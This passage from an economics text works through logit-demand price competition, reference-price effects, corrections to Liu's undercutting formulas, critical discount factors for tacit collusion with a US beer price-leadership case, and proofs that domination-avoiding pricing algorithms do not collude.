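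The two versions can give quite different numbers. If two sellers both charge 1.699, halfway between the two reference prices, the price version gives 50% and the profit version 71%. The profit version is higher because profit rises quickly just above the equilibrium price and flattens near the joint-profit price, so a moderate price increase captures most of the extra profit.

A low profit score can also come from prices that are too high. Lee points out that the score becomes negative if prices are so far above the joint-profit price that too many buyers leave. With four sellers, this happens at a common price above about 2.71.

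The set of allowed prices also affects the scale. In their main experiment, Calvano and colleagues let each seller choose from 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97, in steps of 0.039. The exact equilibrium price, 1.473, is not among them. The prices on either side of it are 1.466 and 1.505, and a common price at either level is an equilibrium, since neither seller gains by moving to another allowed price. Calvano and colleagues give the profit gain as about −2% at the lower price and 12% at the higher one, so two sellers can score 12% in this experiment without any coordination.

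## A pricing game in which total sales also respond to price

When buyers have an outside option, a price cut brings new buyers into the market, and all of them go to the seller that cut. In another kind of model, total sales grow when the average price falls, and the sellers split that total by the logit rule. Larkin Liu (2024), in *Approximate Nash Equilibrium Learning for n-Player Markov Games in Dynamic Pricing*, used a game of this kind to train pricing software and derived a condition for when undercutting pays. The derivation contains errors, and correcting them raises the price above which undercutting pays from about 2.9 to about 4.9 in the paper's first market scenario.

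The formulas discussed here come from Liu's 2022 preprint. The version in the EPIA 2024 conference proceedings has the same title and abstract.

### The model

N sellers have no costs, so a seller's margin is simply its price. They split total sales by the logit rule, and Liu writes a for 1/μ. Total sales Q depend on the average price p̄ and on a reference price ρ, the price that buyers remember and expect:

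Q = b₀ − b₁p̄ − b₂(p̄ − ρ)

All three b's are positive. The b₁ term is the ordinary effect of price on demand. The b₂ term lowers sales further when the average price is above what buyers are used to, and raises them when it is below. Within one period, an increase of 1 in the average price therefore reduces total sales by γ = b₁ + b₂. A seller's expected profit is its price times its win probability times Q.

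In the first scenario there are three sellers and μ is 10. Scaling sales to make b₀ equal 100 gives a b₁ of about 7 and a b₂ of about 20.6, so γ is about 27.6. When all three sellers charge 4 and buyers expect 4, total sales are 72, and each seller sells 24 units and earns 96. Because μ is so large, a seller that cuts its price by 1 raises its share only from 33.3% to 35.6%. Most of the sales it gains come from growth in total sales.

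### Reference prices

Guo, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Learning in Dynamic Competition with Reference Effects Under Logit Demand*, describe reference prices as expectations that buyers form from past prices and use to judge the current one. A price above the reference feels like a surcharge and a price below it like a discount. The idea comes from adaptation-level theory in psychology.

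Some models build the reference from memory, and others from the rival prices a buyer sees when choosing. Guo and colleagues cite a comparison in which the best fit came from a memory model that gives each product a reference based on its own past prices. The usual formula updates the reference a little in each period:

new ρ = αρ + (1 − α) × current price

The memory parameter α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.8 and the price drops from 4 to 3 and stays there, the reference moves from 4 to 3.80 after one period and to 3.64 after two.

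A high price today thus reduces current sales but makes later prices look better. *Estimating Dynamic Infinitesimal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness* (2026) simulates a market with this trade-off in which the analyst cannot observe buyers' reference prices.

Liu uses a single reference price for the whole market, as does *No-regret Learning in Price Competitions under Consumer Reference Effects* (2020). The 2020 paper treats the reference as a price posted by an extra firm called "nature", whose cost is lowest when its price equals a weighted average of the two real sellers' prices. In each period, nature moves its price partway towards that average, which reproduces the memory formula.

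### Liu's condition for undercutting

Liu writes the profit ratio for a cut d from a common price p as a "gain function" with three factors. In the notation used so far, it is

G(d) = Φ(d) × (1 + γd/Q) × (1 − d/p)

The factor Φ(d) is the share ratio from the simplest market, although the printed formula omits *a* from some of the exponents. The second factor is the growth in total sales, and the third is the fall in the seller's price.

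Since Φ(d) is above 1 for any price cut, Liu sets it aside and looks for cuts at which the other two factors multiply to more than 1. Multiplying them out gives d < p − Q/γ. Such cuts exist only if p is above Q/γ, and substituting the formula for Q turns this into

p > (b₀ + b₂ρ)/(2γ)

In the first scenario, where the reference price equals the common price, the limit is about 2.89. Liu concludes that a seller cannot profit from undercutting when the common price is below this limit.

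This conclusion does not follow even if the gain function is right. Above the limit, the growth in total sales is enough to offset the price cut, even without a gain in share. Below the limit, the extra share can still make up the difference. The slope of this gain function at d = 0 is (N − 1)/(Nμ) + γ/Q − 1/p, which is already positive at prices above about 2.49.

### One seller moves the average only a little

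The gain function itself has a larger problem. Total sales depend on the average price, and one seller that cuts its price by d lowers the average by only d/N. The appendix instead evaluates total sales at the deviator's own price, as if the whole market had become cheaper by d. Using the average gives

G(d) = Φ(d) × (1 + γd/(NQ)) × (1 − d/p)

A small cut then pays when

(N − 1)/(Nμ) + γ/(NQ) > 1/p

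The first term, a(N − 1)/N in Liu's notation, is the gain in share. The second term, which is new, is the proportional gain in total sales. If total sales are fixed, γ is 0 and the condition is the earlier one, that the margin must exceed m*.

In the first scenario, the threshold is about 4.85. At that price, the growth in total sales contributes about twice as much to the gain as the growth in share. With fixed total sales, the threshold would be 15, a price at which this market would have no sales.

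The table shows how a cut of 0.10 changes the deviator's profit in the first scenario. The reference price equals the common price in every row.

| Common price | Ignoring the gain in share | Liu's gain function | Sales at the average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | −1.4% | −0.8% | −2.9% |
| 2.70 | −0.4% | +0.2% | −2.0% |
| 4.00 | +1.2% | +1.9% | −0.6% |
| 6.00 | +3.0% | +3.7% | +0.6% |

If a small price cut lowers a seller's profit, a larger one does too. The slope of log G is the sum of the proportional effects on share, total sales and margin, and all three become less favourable as the cut deepens. Profit therefore has a single peak, as in the simplest market.

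The threshold above which undercutting is profitable also depends on the price buyers expect. It is about 3.6 if they expect a price of 2 and about 6.1 if they expect 8. Suppose the sellers always charge the threshold price and buyers then come to expect it. Starting from an expected price of 8, the sellers charge about 6.1, then 5.4, then 5.1, and the price settles at 4.85. Guo and colleagues call this a stationary Nash equilibrium because no seller gains by changing its price and the expected price no longer changes.

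### When a cut helps the rivals

The product (1 + γd/Q)(1 − d/p) applies when all the sellers cut their prices by d together, because their shares then stay the same and the average price falls by d. So 2.89 is the price above which the three sellers would all gain from a joint sale lasting one period.

If all three sellers cut from 4 to 3.50 while buyers still expect 4, each earns about 100 instead of 96. If only one cuts, it earns about 92, while each rival, still charging 4, earns about 100. The rivals lose a little share but get most of the benefit of the larger market, even though only one seller lowered its price to create it.

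In Liu's game a price cut can help the rivals, whereas it always hurts them in the simplest market and in the market with an outside option. A small cut d lowers a rival's share by a fraction d/(Nμ) but raises total sales Q by a fraction γd/(NQ), so the rival gains whenever γμ is greater than Q. In the first scenario the rivals always gain, because γμ is 276 and total sales are below 100 at any common price that buyers expect.

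The gain from a joint sale is temporary. If the three sellers stay at 3.50, buyers come to expect that price, and each seller's profit drops to about 88. Once the reference price has caught up with a common price p, total sales are b₀ − b₁p, and profit is highest at p = b₀/(2b₁), or about 7.14, where each seller earns about 119. Starting from that price, a group of sellers that considered only the current period would hold a sale, but one that looked further ahead would not.

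### The formula for the best cut

Liu also derives the most profitable cut, to put an upper limit on what undercutting can earn. The derivation replaces Φ(d) with a larger quantity, e^(kd/μ), where k is the sum of the rivals' logit weights. Φ(d) is below e^(d/μ), so this overstates the gain in share whenever k is above 1. k also depends on the arbitrary constant in the weights, which has no effect on the shares.

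Liu makes the decisive error when differentiating. The appendix moves e^(k/μ) outside the derivative and leaves e^d inside, as if e^(kd/μ) were the product of the two. But e^(kd/μ) is e^(k/μ) raised to the power d, so k/μ has to stay with d. After this step, neither the number of sellers nor μ appears in the equation for the best cut. The appendix then solves that equation incorrectly. At any common price between 2 and 11 in the first scenario, its formula takes the square root of a negative number.

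The correct condition for the best cut has no simple solution but is easy to solve numerically:

(1 − s)/μ + γ/(NQ + γd) = 1/(p − d)

Here s is the deviator's win probability after the cut, and Q is total sales before it. Suppose the common price and the reference price are both 8. With three sellers, the best cut is about 2.8, which raises the deviator's profit from 117 to 144. With ten sellers and the same total sales, the best cut is about 1.2, because each seller has less effect on the average price. The appendix's equation, solved correctly, gives a cut of about 7.1 in both cases. With three sellers, a deviator that made this cut would charge 0.90 and lose more than half of its profit.

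### Buyers who remember the cut

Everything so far concerns a single period, but a cut also lowers the price that buyers expect later. Suppose the reference price is the previous period's average, and the deviator cuts by a small d for one period and then returns to p. Total sales rise by γd/N in the first period, and fall short by b₂d/N in the second because buyers expect a slightly lower price. If the seller gives next period's profit a weight δ, the cut pays when

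(N − 1)/(Nμ) + (b₁ + (1 − δ)b₂)/(NQ) > 1/p

With δ = 0, this is the one-period condition. With δ = 0.9, the weight Liu's software uses, the threshold in the first scenario rises from 4.85 to about 7.6. A seller that cares about the future gains less from a brief cut, even if its rivals never react.

With a longer memory, the lost sales are spread over many periods but still add up to b₂d/N. Without discounting, the reference effect only moves sales from later periods to the present. All sellers share the later loss, though, so the rivals bear most of it.

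### Reference prices in the choice between sellers

Guo and colleagues put the reference price into the choice between sellers, so that a seller priced below its own past prices looks more attractive than its rivals. They model two sellers and an outside option, but the effect is easiest to see in the simplest market. Suppose a buyer values each unit of money below the reference price at an extra κ units, on top of the money saved. Near the reference price, buyers then respond to price as if the logit scale were μ/(1 + κ), and the equilibrium margin is

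μN/((1 + κ)(N − 1))

With five sellers, μ = 1, a unit cost of 10 and κ = 0.5, the equilibrium price falls from 11.25 to 10.83. Undercutting hurts a seller only in later periods, when buyers have come to expect its lower price, and this equilibrium assumes that sellers ignore those periods.

Buyers may also dislike a surcharge more than they like a discount (loss aversion). If κ is 0.25 for prices below the reference and 0.75 for prices above it, any common price from about 10.71 to 11.00 is an equilibrium when buyers already expect it. A seller that cuts its price gains too few buyers to increase its profit, and one that raises its price loses too many.

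Guo and colleagues show that two sellers can find the equilibrium without knowing anything about each other. Each seller changes its price in the direction that raises the logarithm of its own revenue, and can work out that direction from its own price and sales and its buyers' sensitivity. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, prices and reference prices both converge to the only stationary equilibrium.

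*Equilibrium Transition and Cartel Formation* (2026) applies a similar idea to daily prices and sales in a study of a price cartel among three Chilean pharmacy chains. Buyers of each medicine choose one of the three chains or none, following the logit rule. A recent price increase or cut can affect demand beyond the effect of the current price, and a chain that prices far enough below its rivals attracts additional buyers.

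This last feature can make the test for a small cut unreliable. When five sellers charge the equilibrium price of 11.25, a seller that cuts its price by 0.10 loses 0.4% of its profit. But if a cut of 0.30 or more also raised the seller's logit weight by a quarter, cutting to 10.95 would win it 297 buyers instead of 200 and raise its profit by 13%. Where demand jumps like this, one has to check deep cuts separately.

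### Training software on the game

Liu aimed to have software sellers learn an equilibrium. One neural network estimates the long-run value of each combination of prices at each reference price. A search procedure then estimates how much any one seller could gain by changing its behaviour, and a second network looks for behaviour that minimises this gain. In runs with three and five sellers, average profit per period mostly settled within a range that Liu had calculated for equilibria. Sellers using a simpler learning method that ignored rivals' incentives generally earned less.

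The learning method does not use the appendix's formulas, so their errors do not affect the measured profits. They do affect the range, which covers the prices at which the calculated gain from undercutting is below 0.0001. The printed formula for the best cut gives no usable answer at most prices. If Liu evaluated the gain function directly instead, the top of the range is too low, because that function makes undercutting look profitable from 2.49 rather than 4.85. The test also ignores price rises, so it wrongly counts low prices as equilibria. At a common price of 2.20, no cut is profitable, but a seller that raises its price by 0.10 earns 2.7% more. A price inside this range is therefore weak evidence that the software found an equilibrium.

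## When rivals retaliate

So far, a seller that undercut kept its gain because its rivals did not change their prices. Sellers that compete repeatedly can respond to a price cut, and fear of that response may keep prices above equilibrium even when undercutting would be profitable for one period.

If the same N sellers set prices in every period and know which period is the last, they all charge the equilibrium price in that period because nobody can retaliate afterward. Nothing a seller does in the period before can change that, so they all charge the equilibrium price then too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. If nobody knows which period will be the last, this argument doesn't apply, because it has to start from a known last period.

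### The critical discount factor

The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a seller puts on next period's profit compared with this period's. Profit t periods away has weight δᵗ. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, relates δ to the interest rate R by δ = 1/(1 + R).

The simplest threat is that all sellers keep the common price until someone undercuts, then charge the equilibrium price permanently. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that a threat works only if it costs the undercutter enough and the others would want to carry it out. Sellers would always want to return to the equilibrium price if they expect the others to do so, by the definition of an equilibrium. A price war below that price would hurt the undercutter more, but the sellers would need some further reason to wage it.

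Let K be a seller's profit per period at the common price, U its profit in the period when it makes the best undercut, and E its equilibrium profit. Keeping the common price for ever is worth K + δK + δ²K + …, which adds up to K/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth U now and E in every later period, or U + δE/(1 − δ). The seller keeps the common price if

K/(1 − δ) ≥ U + δE/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ and solving for δ gives the critical discount factor:

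δ* = (U − K)/(U − E)

The numerator is the one-period temptation. The denominator is the temptation plus K − E, the profit lost in each later period.

When the goods are identical, the sellers split the total profit equally, so K is 1/N of it. A seller that undercuts by a cent takes practically all of it. Price then falls to cost, so E is zero. The formula gives δ* = 1 − 1/N, which is 1/2 for two sellers, 2/3 for three and 3/4 for four. This holds at every price between cost and the joint-profit price.

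For two sellers at the joint-profit price of the standard test market, K is 0.337, U is 0.412 and E is 0.223. The temptation is 0.074 and the later loss is 0.115 per period, so δ* is 0.074/0.189, or 0.39. The table repeats the calculation for more sellers.

| Sellers | One-period temptation | Loss in each later period | δ*, logit | δ*, identical goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.115 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
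| 3 | 0.124 | 0.130 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.154 | 0.120 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.216 | 0.071 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Retaliation is harsher when goods are identical because it eliminates all profit, while a logit seller still earns its equilibrium profit. But undercutting also pays much more when goods are identical. With two sellers, it doubles the undercutter's profit, compared with a 22% gain under logit demand.

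### How quickly and how long rivals respond

A δ* of 0.56 corresponds to an interest rate of 78% per period. If sellers change their prices every month, no ordinary interest rate comes near that. The rivals' delay in responding matters more. If they take T periods, the undercutting seller gets U for all of that time, and the condition becomes δ^T ≥ δ*. Four logit sellers who value next year's profit at 0.9 of this year's can still hold the joint-profit price if retaliation follows within about five years. With identical goods, the limit is a little under three years.

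Retaliation also need not last forever to deter undercutting. Suppose the sellers charge the equilibrium price for one period after an undercut and then return to the common price. Over the two periods, a seller's discounted profit is K + δK if it holds the price and U + δE if it undercuts, so it holds if δ is at least (U − K)/(K − E). In the test market, this threshold is 0.65 for two sellers and 0.96 for three. For four it is 1.29, which δ cannot reach, so the punishment has to last longer than one period.

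Ivaldi and colleagues show that, with identical goods, a seller with market share s will not undercut if its discount factor δ is at least 1 − s. Sellers may differ in patience, and a less patient seller needs a larger share. Two sellers with discount factors of 0.3 and 0.8 need shares of at least 70% and 20%, and the remaining 10% can go to either. According to *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, sellers who can divide the market as they like can keep the price above cost exactly when their average discount factor exceeds (N − 1)/N.

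These conditions only show whether a high price could last. Ivaldi and colleagues note that economic theory gives little guidance on whether sellers in a particular industry will settle on a high price, or which one.

### Prices slightly above equilibrium

With identical goods, sellers can sustain either every price up to the joint-profit price or no price above cost. Under logit demand, the critical discount factor for sustaining a price depends on that price.

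Suppose the common price in the simplest market is a small amount Δ above the equilibrium price. As before, the best undercut gains about (N − 1)²Δ²/(2N³μ) per buyer in the market. Losing the high price costs only Δ/N in each later period, but this loss shrinks more slowly with Δ than the temptation does, so δ* approaches zero:

δ* ≈ (N − 1)²Δ/(2N²μ)

For any positive discount factor, some price above the equilibrium price satisfies the condition. The table shows this for the earlier market with five sellers and 1,000 buyers, where the equilibrium price is 11.25.

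| Common price | One-period temptation | Loss in each later period | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.35 | 0.65 | 20 | 0.03 |
| 11.75 | 16.8 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 12.50 | 109 | 250 | 0.30 |
| 15.00 | 947 | 750 | 0.56 |
| 20.00 | 3,848 | 1,750 | 0.69 |

The critical discount factor δ* keeps rising with the price but stays below (N − 1)/N, its value for identical goods, which is 0.8 here. The inequality δ* < (N − 1)/N is equivalent to U < NK − (N − 1)E. In this market NK is the margin m and (N − 1)E is μ, so the right-hand side is m − μ. The best undercut earns U = m − μ − d, where d is the size of the cut, so the inequality always holds.

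With identical goods, five sellers, each with a discount factor of 0.3, must sell at cost. Under the logit rule with μ = 1, they can sustain a price of nearly 12.50 and almost double their equilibrium profit.

Ivaldi and colleagues mention in a footnote that the all-or-nothing result holds only for identical goods. They expect two thresholds in general, one below which sellers can hold no price above equilibrium and another above which they can hold the joint-profit price. Under the logit rule, the lower threshold is zero.

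The same thing happens outside logit demand. Bos and Marini (2018), in *Cartel Stability Under Quality Differentiation*, study sellers whose products differ in quality and who all raise their prices by the same amount h. A seller with a competitive margin of m* has the critical discount factor

δ* = (h/4)/(h/4 + m*)

Again the temptation grows with the square of h, while the loss grows in proportion to h. The formula also shows that the seller with the lowest competitive margin is tempted first, because it loses least when competition returns.

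### Do similar products make collusion harder?

Economists use "collusion" to mean that sellers keep prices above the equilibrium level through the threat of retaliation, whether or not they talk to each other. They have long disagreed about whether collusion is easier when products are similar. Similar products make price competition fiercer, so sellers gain more by avoiding it and lose more by restarting it. But they also make undercutting more rewarding, because a small price cut attracts many buyers.

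In 1983, Raymond Deneckere studied two sellers facing demand from a typical consumer who likes variety. He found that collusion on price was harder when the products were moderately similar than when they were very similar or very different. In the usual linear version of such a market, δ* at the joint-profit price is about 0.50 for nearly unrelated products, rises to about 0.61 as they become more similar, and returns to 0.50 when they are identical. δ* falls again because an undercutter cannot win more than the whole market, while the punishment keeps getting worse as the products become more alike.

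Chang (1991), in *Effects of product differentiation on collusive pricing*, reached a different answer with buyers spread along a line. Two sellers without costs stand at equal distances from the two ends, and a buyer's dislike of a product grows with the square of its distance. Moving the sellers closer together makes their products more alike. In this market, δ* rises steadily with similarity. If t is the equilibrium price and p the joint-profit price, the formulas amount to

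δ* = (p − t)/(p + 3t) when p is at most 3t

δ* = (p − 2t)/(2p − 3t) when p is higher and the undercutter takes every buyer

These give 0.20 when the joint-profit price is twice the equilibrium price, 0.33 when it is three times that price, and values approaching 0.50 as t goes to zero. Chang attributes the disagreement with Deneckere to their different assumptions about buyers.

*Cartel stability and product differentiation* (Ross, 1992) also finds that greater differentiation can make a cartel more stable. By contrast, *Collusive Pricing in Markets for Vertically Differentiated Products* (Häckner, 1994) finds that collusion is easier when products are closer in quality. It concludes that there is no clear theoretical prediction for products that differ in both taste and quality.

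*On Collusion Sustainability and the Elasticity of Substitution* (Escrihuela-Villar, 2026) reports, like Chang, that δ* rises as two products become closer substitutes, but it is weaker evidence. It uses a demand function in which a single number sets how easily buyers switch between the products. Its best-reply formulas ignore the effect of a seller's own price on the overall price level, which is reasonable for one seller among thousands but not for one of two. In its tables for price competition, δ* rises to 0.99 for nearly identical products, although the value for two sellers of identical goods is 1/2.

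None of these papers uses logit demand, where the scale μ measures how different the products are. Under logit demand, the effect of μ on deterrence depends on what happens to the common price. In the simplest market, δ* depends only on N and the ratio m/μ, and rises with that ratio. So if the sellers hold a given price, a smaller μ always makes undercutting harder to deter, as in Chang's market.

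In the test market, the joint-profit price itself changes with μ. The table shows the result for two sellers, with the other parameters unchanged.

| Logit scale μ | Equilibrium price | Joint-profit price | Extra profit per seller at the joint-profit price | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.020 | 1.961 | 0.466 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 1.100 | 1.893 | 0.372 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 1.391 | 1.891 | 0.154 | 0.38 |
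| 0.5 | 1.799 | 2.187 | 0.044 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.401 | 2.853 | 0.025 | 0.46 |

This reverses Deneckere's pattern. The sellers need the least patience when their products are moderately different, with δ* lowest near μ = 0.17. When μ is small, a seller who undercuts wins nearly every customer, and the market resembles Bertrand's. When μ is large, the sellers hardly compete, so the equilibrium price is already close to the joint-profit price and retaliation takes away very little.

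The extra profit, by contrast, falls steadily as the products become more different. Klein and Schinkel, in *Cartel Stability by a Margin*, argue that firms may collude only if they gain enough to cover the risks, such as fines or disputes within the cartel. When they add this requirement, less differentiation makes a cartel more stable. If colluding cost each seller 0.10 per period, it would be worthwhile only in the first three markets in the table.

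### What the critical discount factor leaves out

δ* rises as the number of sellers goes from two to three, four and ten, which suggests that collusion becomes less likely as a market gains sellers. Antitrust authorities reason the same way when they assess mergers. Coleff and Rubbini (2025) argue in a preliminary paper, *On Collusion and the Number of Firms*, that the critical discount factor is an incomplete measure because it captures how patient sellers must be but not how much they gain from colluding.

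In the simplest example, sellers choose quantities instead of prices. With two sellers, a cartel raises each one's profit from $16 to $18, or 12.5%. With eleven, it raises each one's profit from $1 to $3.27, or 227%. As sellers enter, profits fall faster without a cartel than with one, so the reward for colluding can grow.

Patient sellers in the logit test market behave much the same way. At the joint-profit price, two sellers each earn 51% more than in equilibrium, three earn 108% more and four earn 147% more. In absolute terms, the extra profit is largest with three sellers, at 0.130 per buyer, but this depends on the variety each new seller adds. If product quality falls just enough to offset that variety, as in the earlier comparison of two and four sellers, the extra profit declines from 0.115 with two sellers to 0.107 with three and 0.089 with four.

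For impatient sellers, Coleff and Rubbini reverse the usual question by fixing the discount factor and looking for the most profitable price the sellers can hold. The table shows these prices for the test market with δ = 0.2, which is too low to hold the joint-profit price with any number of sellers. The fourth column is the profit gain defined earlier.

| Sellers | Highest price they can hold | Profit each | Profit gain | Increase over equilibrium profit |
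|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.730 | 0.312 | 78% | 40% |
| 3 | 1.605 | 0.189 | 53% | 57% |
| 4 | 1.529 | 0.127 | 38% | 56% |
| 10 | 1.414 | 0.041 | 19% | 49% |

Two sellers who weight next period's profit at only a fifth of today's (δ = 0.2) can still capture more than three quarters of the extra profit from collusion. If we checked only whether δ exceeds 0.39, we would wrongly conclude that they cannot collude at all.

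The last column, however, differs from Coleff and Rubbini's results. In each of their models, the percentage increase grows with the number of sellers at every discount factor. Under logit demand with δ = 0.2, it peaks at three sellers and then falls. In the simplest market, the increase for small δ is about 2Nδ/(N − 1), which falls from 4δ with two sellers towards 2δ as N grows. Logit sellers always keep a margin greater than μ, so entry never makes competition as unattractive as it does in the paper's examples.

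Laboratory evidence supports the view that ease of collusion and the formation of cartels are separate matters. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, had groups of two, four and six players set quantities, with or without the chance to send each other written messages. Pairs kept profits high more easily than larger groups when players could not send messages, but group size made no significant difference when they could. Sellers who can keep profits high without an agreement have less reason to risk making one.

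### Price leadership in US beer

Miller, Sheu and Weinberg (2021), in *Oligopolistic Price Leadership and Mergers*, applied the same condition to the US beer market. Anheuser-Busch InBev (ABI), Miller, Coors and the importers Modelo and Heineken took about 80% of US supermarket beer revenue in the 2000s. Miller and Coors merged their US operations as MillerCoors in June 2008. According to a 2013 Department of Justice complaint, ABI usually announced its annual price increase first, in late summer, and MillerCoors largely followed.

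In the model, ABI announces a "supermarkup", an amount to add to the equilibrium prices in each region. Miller and Coors either add it too or undercut. Any undercutting sends every region back to equilibrium prices. Modelo and Heineken stay outside the arrangement and choose their own most profitable prices. ABI picks the supermarkups that earn it the most without tempting any member of the group to undercut.

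The data cover 13 brands in three pack sizes, sold in 37 regions during four years around the merger. Miller and colleagues model buyers with a logit rule and two refinements from an earlier paper by Miller and Weinberg. Price sensitivity varies with income, and beers compete more closely with one another than with buying no beer. If one product's price rises by 1%, its sales typically fall by 4.7%, but if all beer prices rise by 1%, total beer sales fall by 0.6%.

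Nobody outside the companies knows their costs, so prices alone do not reveal how much of the margin comes from following ABI. At given prices, a larger assumed supermarkup implies lower costs for the group. To separate the two, Miller and colleagues assumed that ABI's costs changed by the same amount as the importers' costs around the 2008 merger. They then looked for the weight on future profits that best fit this assumption and found 0.26, though values from about 0.20 to 0.30 were also consistent with the data.

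With the weight at 0.26, the average supermarkup was $1.20 per 12-pack in 2007 and $1.80 in 2010. The 2010 figure would be $1.27 with a weight of 0.20 and $2.22 with a weight of 0.30. Brewers' median total margin was $4.53, or 44% of the retail price. From 2007 to 2010, the margin on a 12-pack rose from $5.04 to $5.61 for Bud Light and from $3.77 to $5.44 for Coors Light, partly because the merger cut costs. Compared with ordinary competition, price leadership raised the industry's profits by 17% in 2007 and 22% in 2010. Consumers lost between 1.6 and 1.8 times as much as the brewers gained.

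Two simpler explanations fit the data poorly. If the brewers had charged equilibrium prices, ABI's costs would have had to rise by $0.66 per 12-pack relative to the importers'. If ABI had set its preferred price without regard to undercutting, the supermarkups would have been above $4.50, and 17% of the estimated costs would have been negative.

Before the merger, Coors was the brewer that limited ABI's price. Without the merger, according to the simulations, Coors would have earned $11.85 million in 2010 by following ABI, $12.77 million by undercutting and $9.22 million under ordinary competition. The critical discount factor is

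(12.77 − 11.85)/(12.77 − 9.22) = 0.26

which is the estimated weight, because ABI raises the supermarkup until Coors is just willing to follow. Coors was the smallest of the three and, on its main brands, had the lowest margin. This fits the prediction of Bos and Marini, although their market differs from this one in other ways.

The merger removed this constraint. With the merged firm's lower costs, MillerCoors now gained more at the old supermarkup by following ABI than by undercutting it, so ABI could raise the supermarkup further. Miller and colleagues attribute $0.51 of the $0.60 increase between 2007 and 2010 to the merger. They also simulated ABI's purchase of Modelo, which the Justice Department allowed in 2013 only after Modelo's US brands went to another company. If ABI had kept those brands, the supermarkup on domestic beers would have risen by about $0.40. Even with cost savings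 large enough to keep equilibrium prices unchanged, it would have risen by $0.32.

The formula for δ* thus applies to unequal sellers too, but each has its own value of δ* at any given set of prices. The highest value limits the price the group can hold, and using the average would overstate that price. In 2007, Miller and Coors followed ABI's prices, which raised profit above the competitive level by 15% for ABI, 20% for Miller and 25% for Coors. Undercutting would have raised Coors's profit 35% above that level. Coors, the smallest of the three, gained the most from the arrangement in percentage terms but was also the most tempted to break it.

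After the merger, ABI and MillerCoors became nearly equal. Following raised profit by 21% for both, and undercutting would have raised it by 29%. In the two-seller test market, a common price of about 1.59 also raises profit by 21%, but the best undercut adds only another 2 percentage points, and δ* is 0.09, about a third of the value for beer. The importers probably account for part of this difference, since they win buyers whenever the group raises its prices, which reduces what the group can gain.

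The weight of 0.26 combines the brewers' discount factor with the chance that the arrangement ends, the time rivals take to respond and the length of the punishment, so it should not be read as a measure of patience alone. Suppose the discount factor and the chance of continuing are both 0.9 per year. If rivals take two years to respond and the punishment lasts one, the combined weight is 0.27. If they respond after one year and the punishment lasts five, it is 0.74. Miller and colleagues could not distinguish such cases because their data contain no undercutting and no punishment. The one beer price war they cite took place in 1953–1955.

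## Learning algorithms that undercut, and some that do not

The brewers held their prices up because each expected a price cut to bring retaliation. Many sellers now use pricing software that starts with no built-in assumptions about rivals and learns by trial and error which prices earn the most. Some learning algorithms undercut each other until prices are close to equilibrium, while others settle on much higher prices. The outcome depends largely on whether an algorithm considers only current-period profit.

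### Striking out prices

Suppose two sellers compete for buyers who always buy from one of them, μ is 1, and neither seller can charge a margin above 10. The best reply to a rival with a margin of 10 is a margin of 8.05, and the best reply is lower if the rival charges less. Each seller's profit has a single peak in its own margin, so a seller with a margin above 8.05 would earn more at 8.05, whatever its rival charges. Both sellers can therefore rule out every margin above 8.05.

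The highest remaining margin is 8.05, and the best reply to it is 6.37, so both sellers can also rule out every margin above 6.37. The table shows the next steps, along with a market with five sellers.

| Round | Highest margin left, two sellers | Highest margin left, five sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8.05 | 6.85 |
| 2 | 6.37 | 4.28 |
| 3 | 4.98 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 3.91 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.15 | 1.33 |
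| Limit | 2 | 1.25 |

The margins converge to their equilibrium values. Near equilibrium, each round divides the remaining distance by about N, because when the common price changes, the best reply changes by 1/N as much.

The same reasoning works upwards from the lowest price. With two sellers, a margin below 1.28 is never worth charging, even if the rival sells at cost, and the next two rounds raise this floor to 1.67 and 1.84. If prices move in steps, a few prices around the equilibrium survive, as 14 and 15 did in the earlier example.

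A person following this argument must trust that the rival reasons the same way through many rounds, but an algorithm can reach the same result from experience alone.

### Learners that drop losing prices

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* proves this for a broad class of algorithms. In every period, each seller picks a price from a finite list. One can then calculate what every other price on the list would have earned against the rivals' actual prices. Call a price ε-dominated if the same other price would have earned more in all but a fraction ε of past periods. An algorithm is domination-avoiding if, for every δ > 0, there is an ε > 0 such that in the long run it charges ε-dominated prices in at most a fraction δ of periods. This must hold whatever the rivals do.

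When all sellers use such algorithms, they eliminate prices one at a time. If the highest price on the list earns less than a particular lower price whatever rivals charge, it is dominated from the start, and the sellers almost stop charging it. The record of past prices then consists almost entirely of lower ones. Against those, the next-highest price nearly always earns less than a lower one, so the sellers drop it too.

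The general theorem covers any finite game with any number of players, and the players can use different algorithms. The share of periods in which players choose any action that repeated elimination removes goes to zero. Two sellers facing logit demand therefore end up pricing within two steps of the equilibrium price, the limit derived earlier.

Several standard algorithms qualify. Fictitious play charges the best reply to the mix of prices the rival has charged so far. Multiplicative weights gives each price a weight that grows exponentially with the profit it would have earned, and picks a price at random in proportion to the weights. This is the same softmax rule that buyers use to choose among sellers, applied to a seller's choice of price. Follow the perturbed leader adds random noise to each price's past profit and charges the price with the highest total.

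With a fixed learning rate, these algorithms are "mean-based", meaning they rarely charge a price whose average past profit is clearly below that of another price. A price that earns less than another in nearly every period also has a lower average, so every mean-based algorithm is domination-avoiding, but some domination-avoiding algorithms are not mean-based. If the learning rate of multiplicative weights shrinks over time, as it usually does in practice, the algorithm is no longer mean-based but still avoids dominated prices. A seller that runs a separate copy of such an algorithm for each situation, such as each pair of prices in the previous period, also avoids dominated prices.

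The paper also simulates multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader in the standard test market, with 15 allowed prices and a million periods. Both settled at the equilibrium price.

The theorem does not give the speed of the process. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove a similar result for two mean-based sellers of identical goods, and their proof gives an upper limit on the time. The limit is a multiple of k^(3k) periods, where k is the number of allowed prices. For 20 prices, k^(3k) is about 10^78, but the simulations suggest that the process is far quicker.

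### High prices without regret

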